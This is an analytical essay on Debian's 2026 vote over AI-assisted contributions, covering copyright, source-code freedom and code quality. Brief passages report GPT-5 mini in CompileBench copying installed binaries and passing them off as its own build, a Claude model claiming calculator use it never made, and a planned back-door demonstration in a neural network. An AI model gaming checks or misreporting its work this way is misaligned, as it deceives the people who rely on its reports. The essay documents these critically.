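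The German ruling is the most worrying one for anybody who distributes AI output. GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics, that this counted as copying, and that OpenAI also infringed copyright when ChatGPT repeated the lyrics in answer to simple prompts. Although the first-instance decision was open to appeal and concerned famous texts that users had asked for by name, it contradicts the idea that training always breaks the connection to the original work. The court held OpenAI responsible for the output, not the users who typed the prompts, but that would do little to protect Debian, which would itself be publishing the copied code.

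The Munich court also considered an exception in EU law that Glaser had raised. A 2019 EU directive allows text and data mining, which is automated analysis to find things such as patterns and trends. People may copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access to them and the owner hasn't opted out. For works published online, the opt-out must be machine-readable. Glaser read the exception as covering training a model for analysis but not using the model to produce output, so a generative model would need explicit licences or training material in the public domain. Glaser added that no machine-readable way to opt out had existed when the companies gathered much of their data.

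Glaser was right that the mining exception doesn't license a copy that comes out of the model, and the Munich court refused to apply it to memorised lyrics. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks the exception makes all output safe. But Glaser's conclusion goes further, and this reading doesn't show that all output is unsafe, because new code that doesn't reproduce anybody's protected expression needs no exception.

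If a model has copied code into a package, the fix depends on that code's licence. If the licence is permissive, the maintainer can usually add the missing notice and an entry in `debian/copyright`. If the code has no licence, or one that conflicts with the rest of the package, somebody has to replace it. Listing the model as an author would not make `debian/copyright` accurate.

### Do the tool's terms restrict the output?

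Separately from copyright, a company can use a contract to restrict what customers do with its coding assistant's output. Several AI companies have forbidden customers to use it to build competing models. The DFSG don't allow a licence to rule out a field of work, so such a restriction would be unacceptable if it were part of the code's licence.

An AI company's terms of use normally bind only the customer who accepted them, whereas a copyright licence applies to anybody who copies the work. Someone who installs a package from Debian has made no agreement with the company whose model helped to write it, and `debian/copyright` has no entry for such agreements. The contributor is the one at risk, because they may have promised the company something that is hard to reconcile with giving the code to everybody.

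Of the eight proposals, only B dealt directly with the terms of AI tools. It told contributors to make sure that these terms did not conflict with distributing, modifying or using the output in Debian. Stefano Zacchiroli (2026), a computer scientist who later seconded B, agreed with the clause but thought its February title, "Legal Compatibility", would make people think of copyright in the output. Nussbaum changed it to "Tooling Legal Compatibility". Whether a tool's terms are compatible is the easiest of the three copyright and contract questions for contributors to answer, because they can read the terms once for each tool, although companies do change them.

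### Proposal A's argument from clarity

According to Debian's ballot text, Geiger's first argument for the ban was that the DFSG and Debian Policy (the project's technical rules for packages) require "absolute clarity" about copyright and licensing, while the legal status of LLM output is very unclear. Geiger argued that Debian rejects human work whose status is unclear and should not make an exception for LLMs.

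The demand for absolute clarity overstates what Debian does. The DFSG set conditions for licences, but not for how certain anyone has to be about where a line of code came from. Policy does require a statement of copyright and licence, and Debian can be very fussy about the paperwork. In *Free software activity in June 2026*, Colin Watson (2026) described spending two and a half hours revising the `debian/copyright` file of OpenSSH, a widely used tool for secure remote logins, because the DFSG Team was objecting to more and more discrepancies. As far as Watson could tell, the work made no difference to the legal position. But web-mode had been in the archive for years before anyone asked whether its packaging had a licence.

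Geiger was right that the output's status is unclear, but one of his two reasons matters more than the other. The first, that the output may not be copyrightable, affects who can enforce a licence but not whether Debian may distribute the code. The second, that the licences of the training data may apply to the output, could make a package undistributable. But this is likely to be a problem for only a small part of what models write, and a much smaller part when the output is a few lines of standard packaging.

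The comparison with human work was the most disputed part. Debian rejects a human contribution when there's a visible reason to doubt its licence, but it doesn't ask people to prove that they wrote what they submit. Ts'o thought critics held LLMs to a much higher standard than people. Students learn sorting from textbooks whose examples may not be free software, and experienced programmers have often read former employers' proprietary source code, yet Debian doesn't bar either group from contributing. He also imagined a programmer replacing a slow sorting routine with a standard faster one. There are a limited number of ways to write that routine in C, so the programmer might unknowingly reproduce one from a non-free book.

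This is a good reply to the claim that exposure to non-free code taints everything produced afterwards, but a weaker argument that the two cases carry the same risk. A programmer who copies a long function from a former employer usually knows it, and can be asked about it later. But someone who accepts a long function from a model may not know it is a copy, and can't reliably find out by asking the model. Even without proof, Debian learns much more from a contributor's promise that "I wrote this" than from "I didn't knowingly copy this" when a model wrote the code.

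Another problem with Geiger's argument is that it applies equally to upstream software, which Proposal A exempted. If unclear status made LLM output incompatible with the DFSG, it would be just as incompatible in the Linux kernel as in a build file, since the guidelines apply to the whole main archive. When Glaser proposed a different rule that would have covered upstream work made with non-free models, a Developer called Ansgar pointed out that it would remove Linux, the Python interpreter and LLVM from Debian. Geiger had a practical reason to avoid that outcome, but the result was a much bigger exception for LLM output than the one he objected to. The copyright argument alone can't explain why direct contributions should be treated more strictly.

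### Should Debian forbid now and relax later?

In February, Dowland argued that it would be wise to keep LLM output out of Debian for the time being, even if it doesn't already break Debian's rules. He worried that Debian might accept AI-generated work, build more work on top of it, and only later learn that the original was unlawful, which he called a "fruit of the poisoned tree" situation.

Dowland thought it would be safer to forbid some uses and relax the rule later than to try the reverse. He did not expect a vote to end the discussion, since later decisions could refine or overturn the result as evidence came in.

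Kastner objected that courts and legislators would decide what counts as a derivative work, and that Debian had no standing to decide it on principle. Dowland replied that Debian was taking a view through its actions whatever it did. When somebody writes a new software licence, Debian judges whether it is free without waiting for a court to test it. That's a fair point about Debian's habits, but people can judge a licence by comparing its text with the DFSG. Whether one function copies another is a question of fact that they can't settle by reading the guidelines more closely.

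Kastner also argued that large companies' lawyers, who are normally very cautious, must have found no meaningful risk in using LLMs for programming, because nearly all of these companies advertise how much they do it. But a company that keeps its code private is less exposed than a project that publishes all of it, and some AI vendors promise to cover the legal costs of paying customers. Anyone can redistribute Debian's code, and those who do have no such promise.

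The alternative was to wait for credible complaints, as Allbery had recommended in 2024. Allbery expected that direct contributions would not be the largest part of the copyright problem, because the same risk arises in all the upstream software Debian distributes. A ban on AI-assisted packaging would therefore leave most of the risk in place. Allbery also did not expect Debian to agree on the morality of copying, because some members think software copyright should not exist and others believe strongly in an author's right to control a work.

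Which approach is better depends largely on how much work the cleanup would take. Packaging files are mostly short, and a maintainer could rewrite a suspect one in an afternoon. A large Debian tool that people had extended for years on top of generated code would be much harder to fix, so Dowland's worry has some merit there. Waiting for complaints also works much better if Debian can find the affected work. If a court ruled against a particular model, the project would want a list of the contributions made with it, and undisclosed ones would be missing.

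Dowland's argument doesn't support Proposal A very well, because it depends on being able to relax the rule later. An LWN commenter on the 2025 dispute about AI models had warned that anyone who wanted to lift a temporary restriction would have to fight "an entrenched status quo", and suggested stating in the resolution that the restriction was meant to be relaxed. Geiger's text didn't state this, and undoing it would have taken another 3:1 majority. Proposal G needed only a simple majority, so it fitted Dowland's reasoning better.

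### What B, D and E asked contributors to do

All the proposals that allowed AI-assisted work left contributors responsible for its legality, but they differed in how much contributors were told to do to ensure it.

Proposal B asked contributors to check, before submitting AI output that included other people's copyrighted material, that "they have the right to submit it under the relevant open source license". Nussbaum's February draft had also asked them to supply notices, attribution and licence terms for the copied material. Leaving this out of the ballot text probably changed less than it seems to, because many free licences require such notices, and a contributor who omits them doesn't have the right to submit the code under those licences.

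Proposal D said that all AI-assisted work "must comply with the DFSG", but left contributors to work out how. Verhelst, in *Programming and GR 2026 002*, thought that D still implied Proposal B's more detailed requirements. That is a generous reading where copyright is concerned, because the DFSG concern the terms of a licence, not whether anyone has followed them. Code can have a free licence that somebody has broken by deleting the author's name, and Debian would have had to rely on its other rules to catch this.

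Proposal E, the winner, took no position on whether AI output is copyrightable or derived from copyrighted works. Under it, contributors should consider where their material comes from and avoid anything "whose legal status they cannot reasonably justify". Geiger and Kastner could both have accepted that wording and still disagreed about individual patches, because it doesn't define a reasonable justification. Pogorelec (2026), in *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*, noted the tension after the vote: Debian requires licensing for everything in its archive but has declined to say how that applies to model output. The position is uncomfortable but not contradictory, since Debian can require work to be lawful without deciding in advance which work is.

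### Could anybody carry out B's check?

Zacchiroli did not believe that contributors would verify the licence every time they used a tool. He thought they might vet the tools instead, since some coding assistants have a setting that detects when their output matches existing code, and a user only has to switch it on once. Debian could find and fix any remaining violations later, as it already does. He preferred the Linux kernel's wording, which requires all code to be compatible with the kernel's licence and doesn't prescribe a check for each use.

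Nussbaum replied that his clause applied only if the output contained somebody else's material, so contributors should first ask how likely that was. He said much output is trivial, or so closely tied to the surrounding code that it could hardly have come from elsewhere. But if he asked a model to write a Python method that decompresses gzip files without a compression library, he would expect it to return existing code unchanged. In his experience, it was easy to tell from the proposed changes when to worry. He was reluctant to recommend detection tools because most assistants did not have them.

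In the gzip example, the contributor has good reason to be suspicious and can search public code for an unusual line or function name. If they find the original, they can read its licence and follow it. But a text search may find nothing if the model has renamed the variables and reordered a few steps, and will certainly find nothing if the original was never public, so a failed search doesn't show that the code is original. As Pogorelec observed, code that a model reproduces carries no record of its source.

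Finding a match doesn't settle whether the code infringes copyright either. Nussbaum warned Whitton that even refactoring can bring in outside code. In his example, a model merges several similar pieces of code into one general function, a Caesar cipher, which encodes text by shifting each letter along the alphabet. He said the function could probably be found in the training data. But there are few sensible ways to write such a simple function, and copyright gives little or no protection to wording that anybody would have to use. The contributor would have to distinguish a match like this from the gzip case, where a programmer may have made many original choices.

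B's check is therefore feasible if it means looking for obvious copying, but most contributors couldn't establish that no copying took place. Debian's existing tools don't establish this either. Watson spent his hours on OpenSSH getting `debian/copyright` to agree with licensecheck, a program that reads the copyright and licence notices in source files. If a model copies a function without its notice, licensecheck won't detect the copying.

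## Is work made with a proprietary model still free software?

Even if the model copied nobody's code into the build file and `debian/copyright` is accurate, the file could still fall short of Debian's idea of free software. The DFSG require every program to come with its source code as well as a free licence, since the right to change a program is of little use without the source.

The DFSG don't define source code. Debian borrows a test from the GPL, under which the source is the preferred form of a work for making changes to it. For a program written in C, that is the C code and not the machine code that a compiler makes from it. If a tool strips the line breaks from a JavaScript file and shortens its variable names, the result is still JavaScript, but it fails the test because nobody would choose to edit it. Allbery thinks source should also be open to auditing and show people how the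 software was built.

### What is the source of prompted code?

Bdale Garbee, a former project leader who later seconded Proposal E, asked what the preferred form is for code that somebody writes by prompting a model. Nussbaum answered that it is the input to the tool. Taken literally, his answer would keep a lot of prompted code out of Debian's main archive. Debian builds packages in main without network access, using only tools from main, so it couldn't build a package whose source was a prompt for a hosted model.

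Nussbaum's answer fits vibe coding, where people who want a different program change the requirements instead of the code. Nussbaum compared this to using the LLM as a compiler, but thought it made little sense in Debian. The contributor with the build file edited half of it by hand, and the next maintainer will open it in a text editor, so the preferred form for changing it is the file itself.

Another problem with treating prompts as source is that the same prompt can produce different code each time. LWN readers disagreed about how serious this problem is. excors (2026), in *Preferred form of modification*, pointed out that a model calculates the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of one), then picks one with a random number generator. Some services let the user fix the generator's starting point, which usually makes the output repeatable. Another reader replied that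 small differences in hardware or mathematical libraries can still change the result. excors thought this was no worse than the usual difficulties of getting two computers to build identical programs.

Being able to repeat the output isn't enough, though, because the test is about making changes. In another comment under the same title, gf2p8affineqb (2026) argued that an ordinary programming tool has formal rules, so a small edit to its input has a predictable, local effect. Nobody can predict what a model will do with a slightly different prompt. Changing one word of the prompt to correct one line of a generated program could produce a program that differs in many places.

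Coding assistants make this harder still because they combine several model sessions with web searches, local files and the user's corrections, so there may be no single input to publish. Companies also withdraw old models. A contributor who had saved every prompt would then have the supposed source of a program but no way to rebuild it.

So for ordinary Debian work, the generated code is the better answer to Garbee's question, as long as people can read and edit it. None of the eight proposals called for contributors to publish their prompts. Proposal E left the matter to Debian's existing policies on software freedom.

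### Glaser's rule

Glaser's *Counter-Proposal* (2025) sets a much stricter rule, under which anything people make with a generative model can "at most be as free as the model itself". Debian's archive has a main section for free software, a contrib section for free software that depends on something non-free, and a non-free section. Under Glaser's rule, a programmer who got help from a model that belonged in contrib or non-free could not put the result in main. Glaser summed up the proposal as "a hard anti-AI stance (with select exceptions)".

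Glaser argued, in part, that a generative model works like a compiler. In Debian, a free program that can only be built with a non-free compiler belongs in contrib, because anyone who changes the source needs that compiler to build it. But someone who changes an LLM-written C function needs only an ordinary C compiler, so the comparison works only where the prompt is the source, as in vibe coding.

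When Glaser resubmitted the text in February 2026, Ansgar Burchardt replied that the rule would ban the Linux kernel, the Python interpreter, LLVM and everything that depends on them, and asked what the plan was. He thought they would probably be barred from the non-free section too. That follows from another of Glaser's conditions, which barred a model even from non-free if its makers had not complied with the licences of their training data.

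The same day, Ts'o described an upstream example, a series of 61 Linux kernel patches that changed the type of the inode number, which identifies a file on a disk. An LLM generated most of the series and a senior kernel developer checked it. Ts'o called the work drudgery that a person could have done more slowly with search-and-replace and repeated test builds. He added that without the developer's disclosure, which kernel policy requires, it would be very hard to tell that an LLM had been involved.

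Debian couldn't easily remove a change like that, since later kernel code will rely on it. In theory it could stay on an older kernel, as a reader suggested in the comments on Slashdot's *Debian Decides*. Another reader replied that the older versions still receiving fixes will get AI-assisted ones too, so a distribution that did this would have to write all its own fixes without looking at the main kernel's code. Debian has too few volunteers to do that.

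Burchardt's objection shows that the rule is unusable, but a definition of free software can exclude something people need and still be correct. Allbery made this point about AI models in 2025, arguing that the DFSG don't test for usefulness and that Debian keeps even very useful software out of main if it can't offer users all the freedoms. In a comment on LWN's article about the 2025 dispute, geofft called Glaser's rule "hugely impractical" but accepted that this was "not necessarily wrong" for somebody who wanted a hard line against AI.

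A better reason to reject the rule is that the DFSG protect what people can do with software once they have it. Anyone who receives the 61 kernel patches can study, change and share them without using the model, just as if a person had typed every line. Apart from the legal risk in the output, they do not seem to have lost any freedom.

geofft also thought the rule would be bad for free software itself, because it rests on a very broad idea of what counts as a derivative work. Free programs that work with proprietary ones often depend on copyright having limits. One group of programmers works out how a proprietary protocol behaves and writes a specification, and other people write a free program from it. If Debian argued that everything a model produces derives from everything it was trained on, it would be harder to argue that the new program does not derive from the proprietary one.

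### Why did A and G exempt upstream software?

Glaser's rule did not reach the 2026 ballot. Glaser instead seconded Proposal A. Both Proposal A and Proposal G exempted upstream software, and a ban without this exemption would have had little chance of passing, given what Burchardt had pointed out.

In Proposal H, Levsen explained his restraint by writing that Debian "cannot really impose LLM policies on other projects we package and distribute". Debian can't give those projects orders, but it has always imposed its licence rules by refusing to ship software that breaks them. It could not do the same with an LLM policy because it would have to refuse too much software.

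G's exemption is consistent because Spreemann did not call AI output non-free. He was worried about the extra work for other Debian contributors, and an upstream project that accepts a generated patch has its own reviewers to do that work, even if some bugs reach Debian later.

It is harder to defend in A. Suppose a program crashes on startup and a model writes a ten-line fix. If a Debian maintainer had prompted the model, A would have barred the fix. If an upstream developer had prompted the same model and got the same ten lines, the maintainer could have copied them into the Debian package, because A also exempted upstream patches. A maintainer who was also an upstream developer could have submitted the fix upstream first and then copied it into the package.

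Such a rule makes sense as a way to govern how Debian's own contributors work, and Geiger's arguments about newcomers and reviewers support that aim. But concern for software freedom doesn't justify it, because the two fixes are identical and the DFSG apply to both. Geiger seems to have considered the exemption provisional, since his clause allowed for adding upstream projects "at a later date".

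### BitKeeper and other proprietary tools

Debian's contributors have never had to use only free tools. Mahinovs praised Nussbaum's February draft partly because it followed the community's precedent on non-free tools in development. Nussbaum cited the precedent of BitKeeper, a proprietary program that Linux kernel developers began using in 2002 to track changes to their code. He also asked whether Debian should ignore vulnerabilities that proprietary security scanners find.

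BitKeeper was proprietary, but the kernel developed with it was as free in 2004 as it had been in 2001. However, neither BitKeeper nor a security scanner supplies code: BitKeeper recorded changes that people had written, and a scanner reports problems for people to fix. Both precedents fit Proposal G, which would have let people consult a model but not submit its output, at least as well as they fit Nussbaum's proposal.

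BitKeeper's later history counts somewhat against Nussbaum's side. In 2005 the company behind it withdrew the free-of-charge version after a dispute over reverse engineering, and Linus Torvalds had to write a replacement, Git. The kernel developers still had their code, but they had to change how they worked on it. Volunteers who rely on a hosted model could face the same disruption if its owner raises the price or closes their accounts.

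Nussbaum acknowledged that the choice of BitKeeper forced other contributors to use it too, whereas a maintainer who uses an LLM doesn't normally force anyone else to. But if a Debian tool grew so large and tangled that people could change it only with a model's help, they would depend on that model in practice, whatever the licence allowed.

### Would a local model be different?

A contributor can avoid some of this dependence with an open-weight model. Its makers publish its weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how it responds, so other people can download and run it. Nussbaum divided an AI coding tool into the agent on the developer's computer, the provider that runs the model, the model itself and the data behind it. He wrote that Claude Code's agent and model are both proprietary and that the data comes from dubious sources. He saw "some hope" in combinations such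 as Mistral's open-source agent, Vibe, and its open-weight model, Devstral 2.

People who run a model themselves can keep using the same version for as long as they like, and don't have to send embargoed security reports to anyone else. If they use an open-weight model on somebody else's server, the provider receives whatever they send, but another provider can offer the same model if that one shuts down. Nussbaum suggested that organisations friendly to free software could host such models for people without the hardware.

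Hardware is the main obstacle to running a model at home. The largest open-weight models need far more computing power than most volunteers have, so contributors will often have to use a weaker one.

After the vote, someone on Debian's list, quoted by Slashdot, wanted the next discussion to distinguish local from cloud LLMs because they expected local models to give people much better control over "what was the training data and the Freeness of the thing". But downloading a model's weights does not reveal what the developers trained it on, and Nussbaum noted that open-weight models cover only the operation of a model, not its construction. Under Glaser's rule, most open-weight models would therefore be no more acceptable than a closed model.

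Dowland had gone further in February, raising the idea of an LLM trained only on free software with compatible licences. Ts'o replied that this wasn't practical, since training a model to interpret prompts also takes a lot of ordinary text. That text includes mailing list archives, where the licence of a code fragment is often unclear. This makes the idea harder to carry out but doesn't rule it out, because plenty of ordinary prose is also under free licences.

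Privacy and independence are good reasons to prefer local models, but using one does little to make the contribution itself more free. If the build file is its own source, users can do the same things with it whether the model ran on a laptop or in a data centre.

### The 2025 draft resolution

In 2025, Debian tried to settle a separate question, whether an open-weight model is itself free software. Mo Zhou proposed a resolution under which a model with a free licence, but without its original training data or training program, would not meet the DFSG and could not enter main. Formal discussion began on 21 April. Debian's page for the resolution lists eight seconders, including Kastner. A year later he seconded two of the proposals that allowed AI-assisted work, so he clearly distinguished accepting a model's output from accepting the model as free software.

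The dispute was again about the preferred form for making changes. Mahinovs argued that people who adapt an LLM usually start from the finished weights and train them further on their own data, so the weights are the form they prefer to modify. Hartman's *Proposal Alternative* (2025), a rival text, similarly proposed that a model should count as free if people can in practice modify it and its licence is free. Allbery compared further training to using a software library without changing it. Hardly anyone needs to modify the standard C library, but Debian would not ship it without source, because people sometimes do.

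Allbery also worried about tampering. A company could train a model to produce favorable text about its products, and without the training data, others would find this bias much harder to detect and remove. Zhou planned to demonstrate the problem by using a Raspberry Pi to hide a back door in a small neural network, then asking people to repair the network with only its weights.

The draft failed over practical problems before anyone could vote on the principle. In April, one participant asked how many models of this kind were already in main, and nobody had a list. Clint Adams thought there were plenty. Allbery agreed that they seemed to break Debian's existing rule, and admitted packaging one, in the backgammon program gnubg, without ever thinking about it. With a new release only months away, Allbery thought it was a very bad time to change the policy. Others objected to the cost of hosting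 training data.

On 8 May, Zhou wrote in *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025) that the community was "underprepared to vote on this" and that people with other views had had too little time to write their own options. Zhou wanted to scan the archive for affected packages first, which might take a couple of months. The withdrawal was conditional, in case a rival text found enough seconders at the last minute. Hartman formally withdrew his text the same day in *Withdrawing my option* (2025). It had too few seconders anyway, but he wanted to make an accidental vote less likely. Robinson doubted that Debian's constitution allowed Zhou's condition, and pointed out that a resolution lapses once all its options are gone.

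## Is AI-assisted work good enough for Debian?

Geiger's second argument for the ban was that LLM output is not accurate enough for Debian. In the ballot text, he wrote that a model can never "know" whether its output is correct, because it only produces likely combinations of its training data. He accepted that this is good enough in some environments, but argued that it isn't in Debian, which people choose because it is reliable. Ott had made a similar point in February, when he reminded the voting list that Debian could be running in nuclear power plants.

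The rest of Geiger's argument is specific to packaging. He wrote that every source package is unique, and that packaging syntax and best practice have changed over the years. Because the archive still contains packages from many periods and a model learns from all of them, he expected a generated package to mix old and new practice and to be "generally unfit for upload". An experienced packager might find limited use for such a draft, but a newcomer would not know how to fix it. He thought the same concerns applied to documentation, translations and everything else the ban covered.

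### What goes wrong in a generated package

Most packages use debhelper, a set of programs that carry out the routine steps of building a package. Its behaviour differs between numbered compatibility levels, so each package has to declare which level it expects. Packagers used to put the number in a separate file, `debian/compat`, but the newer practice is to put it in the list of things the package needs for building. A model trained on thousands of examples of each might do both, but this does little harm because debhelper then stops with an error that nobody can miss.

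Geiger's own examples are easier to overlook. The first is "watch files that do not work". Debian's tools use the file `debian/watch` to find new upstream versions, usually with a web address and a pattern for the file name. If upstream calls its release "release-2.1" and the model wrote a pattern that matches "v2.1", the tools find nothing. The package still builds and installs normally, but its maintainer may miss a new version that fixes a security hole. The file's format has also changed. Version 5, which arrived in 2025, uses named fields instead of the older compact lines, and a model trained before then will have had few or no examples to learn from.

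Geiger also mentioned "overrides out of context". Debian's lintian program warns packagers about common mistakes. When a warning is wrong, or the packager has a good reason to ignore it, they can add an override that silences it for that package. If a model copies the override into a different package, it may hide a real fault.

"Imaginary copyright" means the model fills in `debian/copyright` with a plausible name, year and licence that don't match the upstream files. Lintian can check the file's format but not whether the person listed wrote the program.

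In all of these cases except the override, the correct answer is a fact about one upstream project. A model can't reliably recall such facts from training, but a coding agent can look them up by reading the copyright notices in the upstream source or running the watch file to see whether it finds the latest release. Geiger's description therefore fits a chatbot writing a package from memory better than it fits the agents people were using by 2026. Agents are still weaker where no program can check the answer, such as when judging whether an override is justified.

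People have also tried to address outdated practice directly. cosgroveb's *debian-packaging*, a plugin for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, loads reference documents for the package's programming language so that the model doesn't have to rely on its training. Lucas Nussbaum suggested that contributors could have an AI review their code before submitting it, much as Debian already recommends running lintian first. Neither the plugin's page nor Nussbaum's message gives results, so it's hard to say how much either would help.

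### What Proposal A's sources support

Geiger cited three sources for the claim that LLM output has well-known accuracy problems. None is about packaging, and only one is research.

The first is a November 2023 interview, Northeastern University's *What are AI chatbots actually doing when they ‘hallucinate’?* In it Usama Fayyad, who directs an AI institute at the university, says that language models "do not know the difference between a correct sequence and an error", which is very close to Geiger's wording. The article also reports tests by a startup, Vectara, in which OpenAI's models made things up about 3% of the time and a Google chatbot 27%. These figures are for chatbots that are now three years old, and they don't cover code. Fayyad's remedy was for people to keep checking and correcting the output, as contributors are asked to do under Proposal E.

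*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, traced some of the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, arrives at its answers. Geiger linked to the part about whether the reasoning a model writes down matches what happens inside it. When the researchers asked for the cosine of 23,423, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. They found no sign of any calculation, though their method could have missed one. When the user suggested an answer, the model worked backwards from it and made up a step that would lead there. A packager who asks a model to explain its own patch may likewise get an explanation that doesn't match how the model produced it.

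But the same paper gives evidence against Geiger's claim that a model "merely produces syntactically likely combinations" of its training data. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first arrived at Texas and then at Austin. To check this, the researchers replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California, and the answer changed to Sacramento.

Lindsey and colleagues also found a mechanism that makes the model decline to answer when it doesn't recognise a name. The mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the model hasn't learned the fact in question. For example, the model credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper that other people wrote. So the mechanism was some indication of what this model had learned, but not a reliable one. The researchers say their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter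 of the prompts they tried.

Geiger's last source is a MarketWatch report of a 2023 conversation between OpenAI head Sam Altman and Salesforce head Marc Benioff. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI chief* (2023) covers the same exchange. Altman said that much of the value of these systems is related to their hallucinations, which are tied to their creativity, and that OpenAI was working on making them factual when people want facts. The admission is interesting because Altman sells chatbots, but it doesn't show how often a model gets a package's build file wrong.

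Geiger cited nothing for his description of generated packages. The errors he lists are plausible, and he and other Developers may well have seen them. But without knowing how many generated packages had these errors, or which models people had used, we can't tell whether he was describing typical packages or the worst ones.

### People write bad packages too

Allbery replied to the quality argument by saying that people also write very bad code, and Garbee agreed. The point was that Debian already has to deal with bad work, whoever or whatever produced it. Allbery was not defending the tools, and had written in 2024 that the evidence so far mostly raised questions about the "standards and taste of AI advocates". Haber agreed in February that Debian should judge contributions by quality and correctness, and he later built Proposal E on that principle.

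The reply works well against the general claim, because packagers were copying each other's build files, including the outdated parts, decades before they had LLMs. If a person and a model can both produce a package that mixes practices from 2005 and 2025, the mixture is the reason to reject it, whether or not an LLM was used.

Some people also reported good results. In the February thread, a participant who had used LLMs extensively for about three years said he asked Claude Code to package a Python program. In about ten minutes, it produced what he called a very complete starting point, including the dependency list, changelog and description, though he added that somebody still had to review it. This was close to the easiest possible case, because the program was his own. He knew who held the copyright and where new versions would appear, so he could have spotted an imaginary copyright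 holder immediately. He didn't say whether the package had passed a Debian review.

A better example comes from an experienced packager working on packages already in Debian. Benencia (2026), in *Debian contributions*, wrote that LLMs had helped with most of his recent work. In one month's log, he fixed a bug that made the file-recovery program foremost read memory it shouldn't, and added an automated test that checks whether foremost can recover a hidden file. He also closed a bug in the debugger pudb that had been open since 2014. A faulty test he added to another package, shoelaces, delayed the web browser Chromium's move into "testing", but he fixed it the day it was reported. Benencia doesn't say which parts a model wrote, so it is unclear whether one was responsible for the successes or the failure. He says he trusts himself with these tools because he has been packaging for years and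 notices when the results are inadequate.

Allbery's reply that people write bad code too doesn't answer Geiger's narrower claim, that newcomers can't spot the errors. Newcomers who write a watch file by hand have to work out what the pattern does, and if they aren't sure about it, they usually know that and can ask someone. A generated package looks equally finished everywhere, so a newcomer may not know which part to ask about. Simon Richter went further in March, arguing that the person overseeing an AI must be able to do the task unassisted and to judge the quality of the solution repeatedly. He accepted that some advocates of AI were qualified to do this, but not everyone who wants to contribute is.

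Proposal E expects contributors to understand AI output, but this doesn't solve the problem, because a newcomer who can't tell that the watch file is wrong won't realize they don't understand it.

Still, Geiger's argument about newcomers doesn't fully justify a ban. A Developer has to review newcomers' work before uploading it, though this takes time. The ban would also have covered experienced packagers who, by Geiger's own account, might find some use for the tools. He wanted one rule because Debian is not a closed group of experts who never leave. But Debian already distinguishes between people it trusts to upload and everyone else, and it could have based its rule on that distinction, much as Rust does for critical parts of its compiler.

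Models may also help newcomers become competent. Hertzog (2026), in *Debian's General Resolution on AI and LLM*, expects LLMs to help part of the next generation learn computing "and even Debian packaging", although he would make the technology disappear if he could. A newcomer can ask a model what each line of a watch file does and then check the answer in Debian's documentation. Skipping the check is risky. Allbery warned in 2024 that anyone who relies on an AI summary of Debian Policy is fully responsible for the resulting failures, and that Policy's editors have no time to deal with them.

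### What studies of AI-assisted code have found

Comparisons of AI-assisted and human code give mixed results, partly because they measure different things. Pogorelec described an analysis by OX Security, which sells security products, of more than 300 code repositories, 50 of which used tools such as Copilot, Cursor or Claude. According to the analysis, the models' code was no worse than people's line for line, but its volume was a problem.

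CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, reported a less favourable result in its *State of AI vs Human Code Generation Report* (2025). It ran its product on 470 proposed changes to open-source projects and found an average of 10.8 issues in those written with AI and 6.5 in the rest. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since a longer change can contain more problems without being worse per line. CodeRabbit also had to infer which changes were AI-assisted, and the issues it counted include matters of style. Both companies have an interest in the results.

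*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared more than 500,000 samples of Python and Java. The models' code was generally simpler and more repetitive than the human code and had fewer maintainability problems, but it contained more high-risk security flaws. These findings are more relevant to new functions generated for Debian's own tools than to a package's build file, which is mostly instructions to other programs.

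Debian packages outlive their maintainers' interest in them, so the most useful experiment is probably *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), which tested how easily other programmers could develop AI-assisted code further. In it, 151 people, nearly all of them professional programmers, worked on a Java web application. Some added a feature with AI help and others without it. A new group of programmers then developed the results further without AI and without knowing how the code had been written. There was no significant difference between the AI-assisted code and the rest in how long this took or in the quality of the resulting code. This is good evidence that AI-assisted code isn't inevitably a burden on the next person, but one round of changes to one small application can't show what happens over ten years.

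Longer-term evidence from real projects is less comforting. Hao He, Courtney Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, compared 807 open-source projects that had adopted the AI code editor Cursor with similar projects that had not. The adopters produced much more code for a month or two, but the advantage then faded. Warnings from automated code checkers rose by about 30% and code complexity by about 40%, and these increases lasted. Projects weren't randomly assigned to use Cursor, so the adopters may have differed in other ways, such as being about to grow rapidly.

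Code can also pass automated tests and still be unacceptable to a maintainer. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, the evaluation group METR (2026) asked maintainers of three open-source projects to review changes written by AI agents. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests, though the agents, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to comments. The finding probably applies fairly well to Debian, because a package can build, install and pass its tests even if it has a useless watch file and names the wrong copyright holder.

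All of these studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are considerably better at programming. None of the studies tested Debian packaging. The software company Quesma came closer with *CompileBench* (2025), which gave 19 models 15 tasks that involved building open-source programs from source, some of them decades old. When GPT-5 mini struggled to compile a 2003 version of the basic Unix commands, it copied the ones already installed on the machine and presented those instead, but the benchmark's checks caught this. Building is only part of packaging, but an agent working on a package could similarly silence a lintian warning instead of fixing the fault.

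Even a low rate of such behaviour would matter for bulk work. If an agent cut corners in one file out of a hundred, the contributor who modernises 400 build files would have to find about four bad ones.

### Would Debian stop simplifying?

Joey Hess had a different worry, which doesn't depend on models making mistakes. Hess wrote debhelper and left Debian in 2014 after about 18 years. When he joined, build files were long and full of repetitive instructions, and packagers often copied one from another package and adjusted it until it worked. Debhelper first replaced the repetition with a standard series of commands, and later made even most of those unnecessary. Many packages now need only this in `debian/rules`:

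```
#!/usr/bin/make -f
%:
	dh $@
```

The first line specifies which program should read the file, and the other two pass every request to debhelper, which determines the steps. Hess thinks even these three lines are unnecessary and remain only because of a legalistic reading of a policy document.

Hess feared that LLMs would remove the incentive for this kind of work. People who have to write a tedious file by hand for every package have a good reason to make the file unnecessary, but they lose that reason if a model can write it for them. He thought that if he had had an LLM thirty years ago, he might have just used it to generate the long build files, and Debian would have kept all its complexity, along with any policies that create pointless work.

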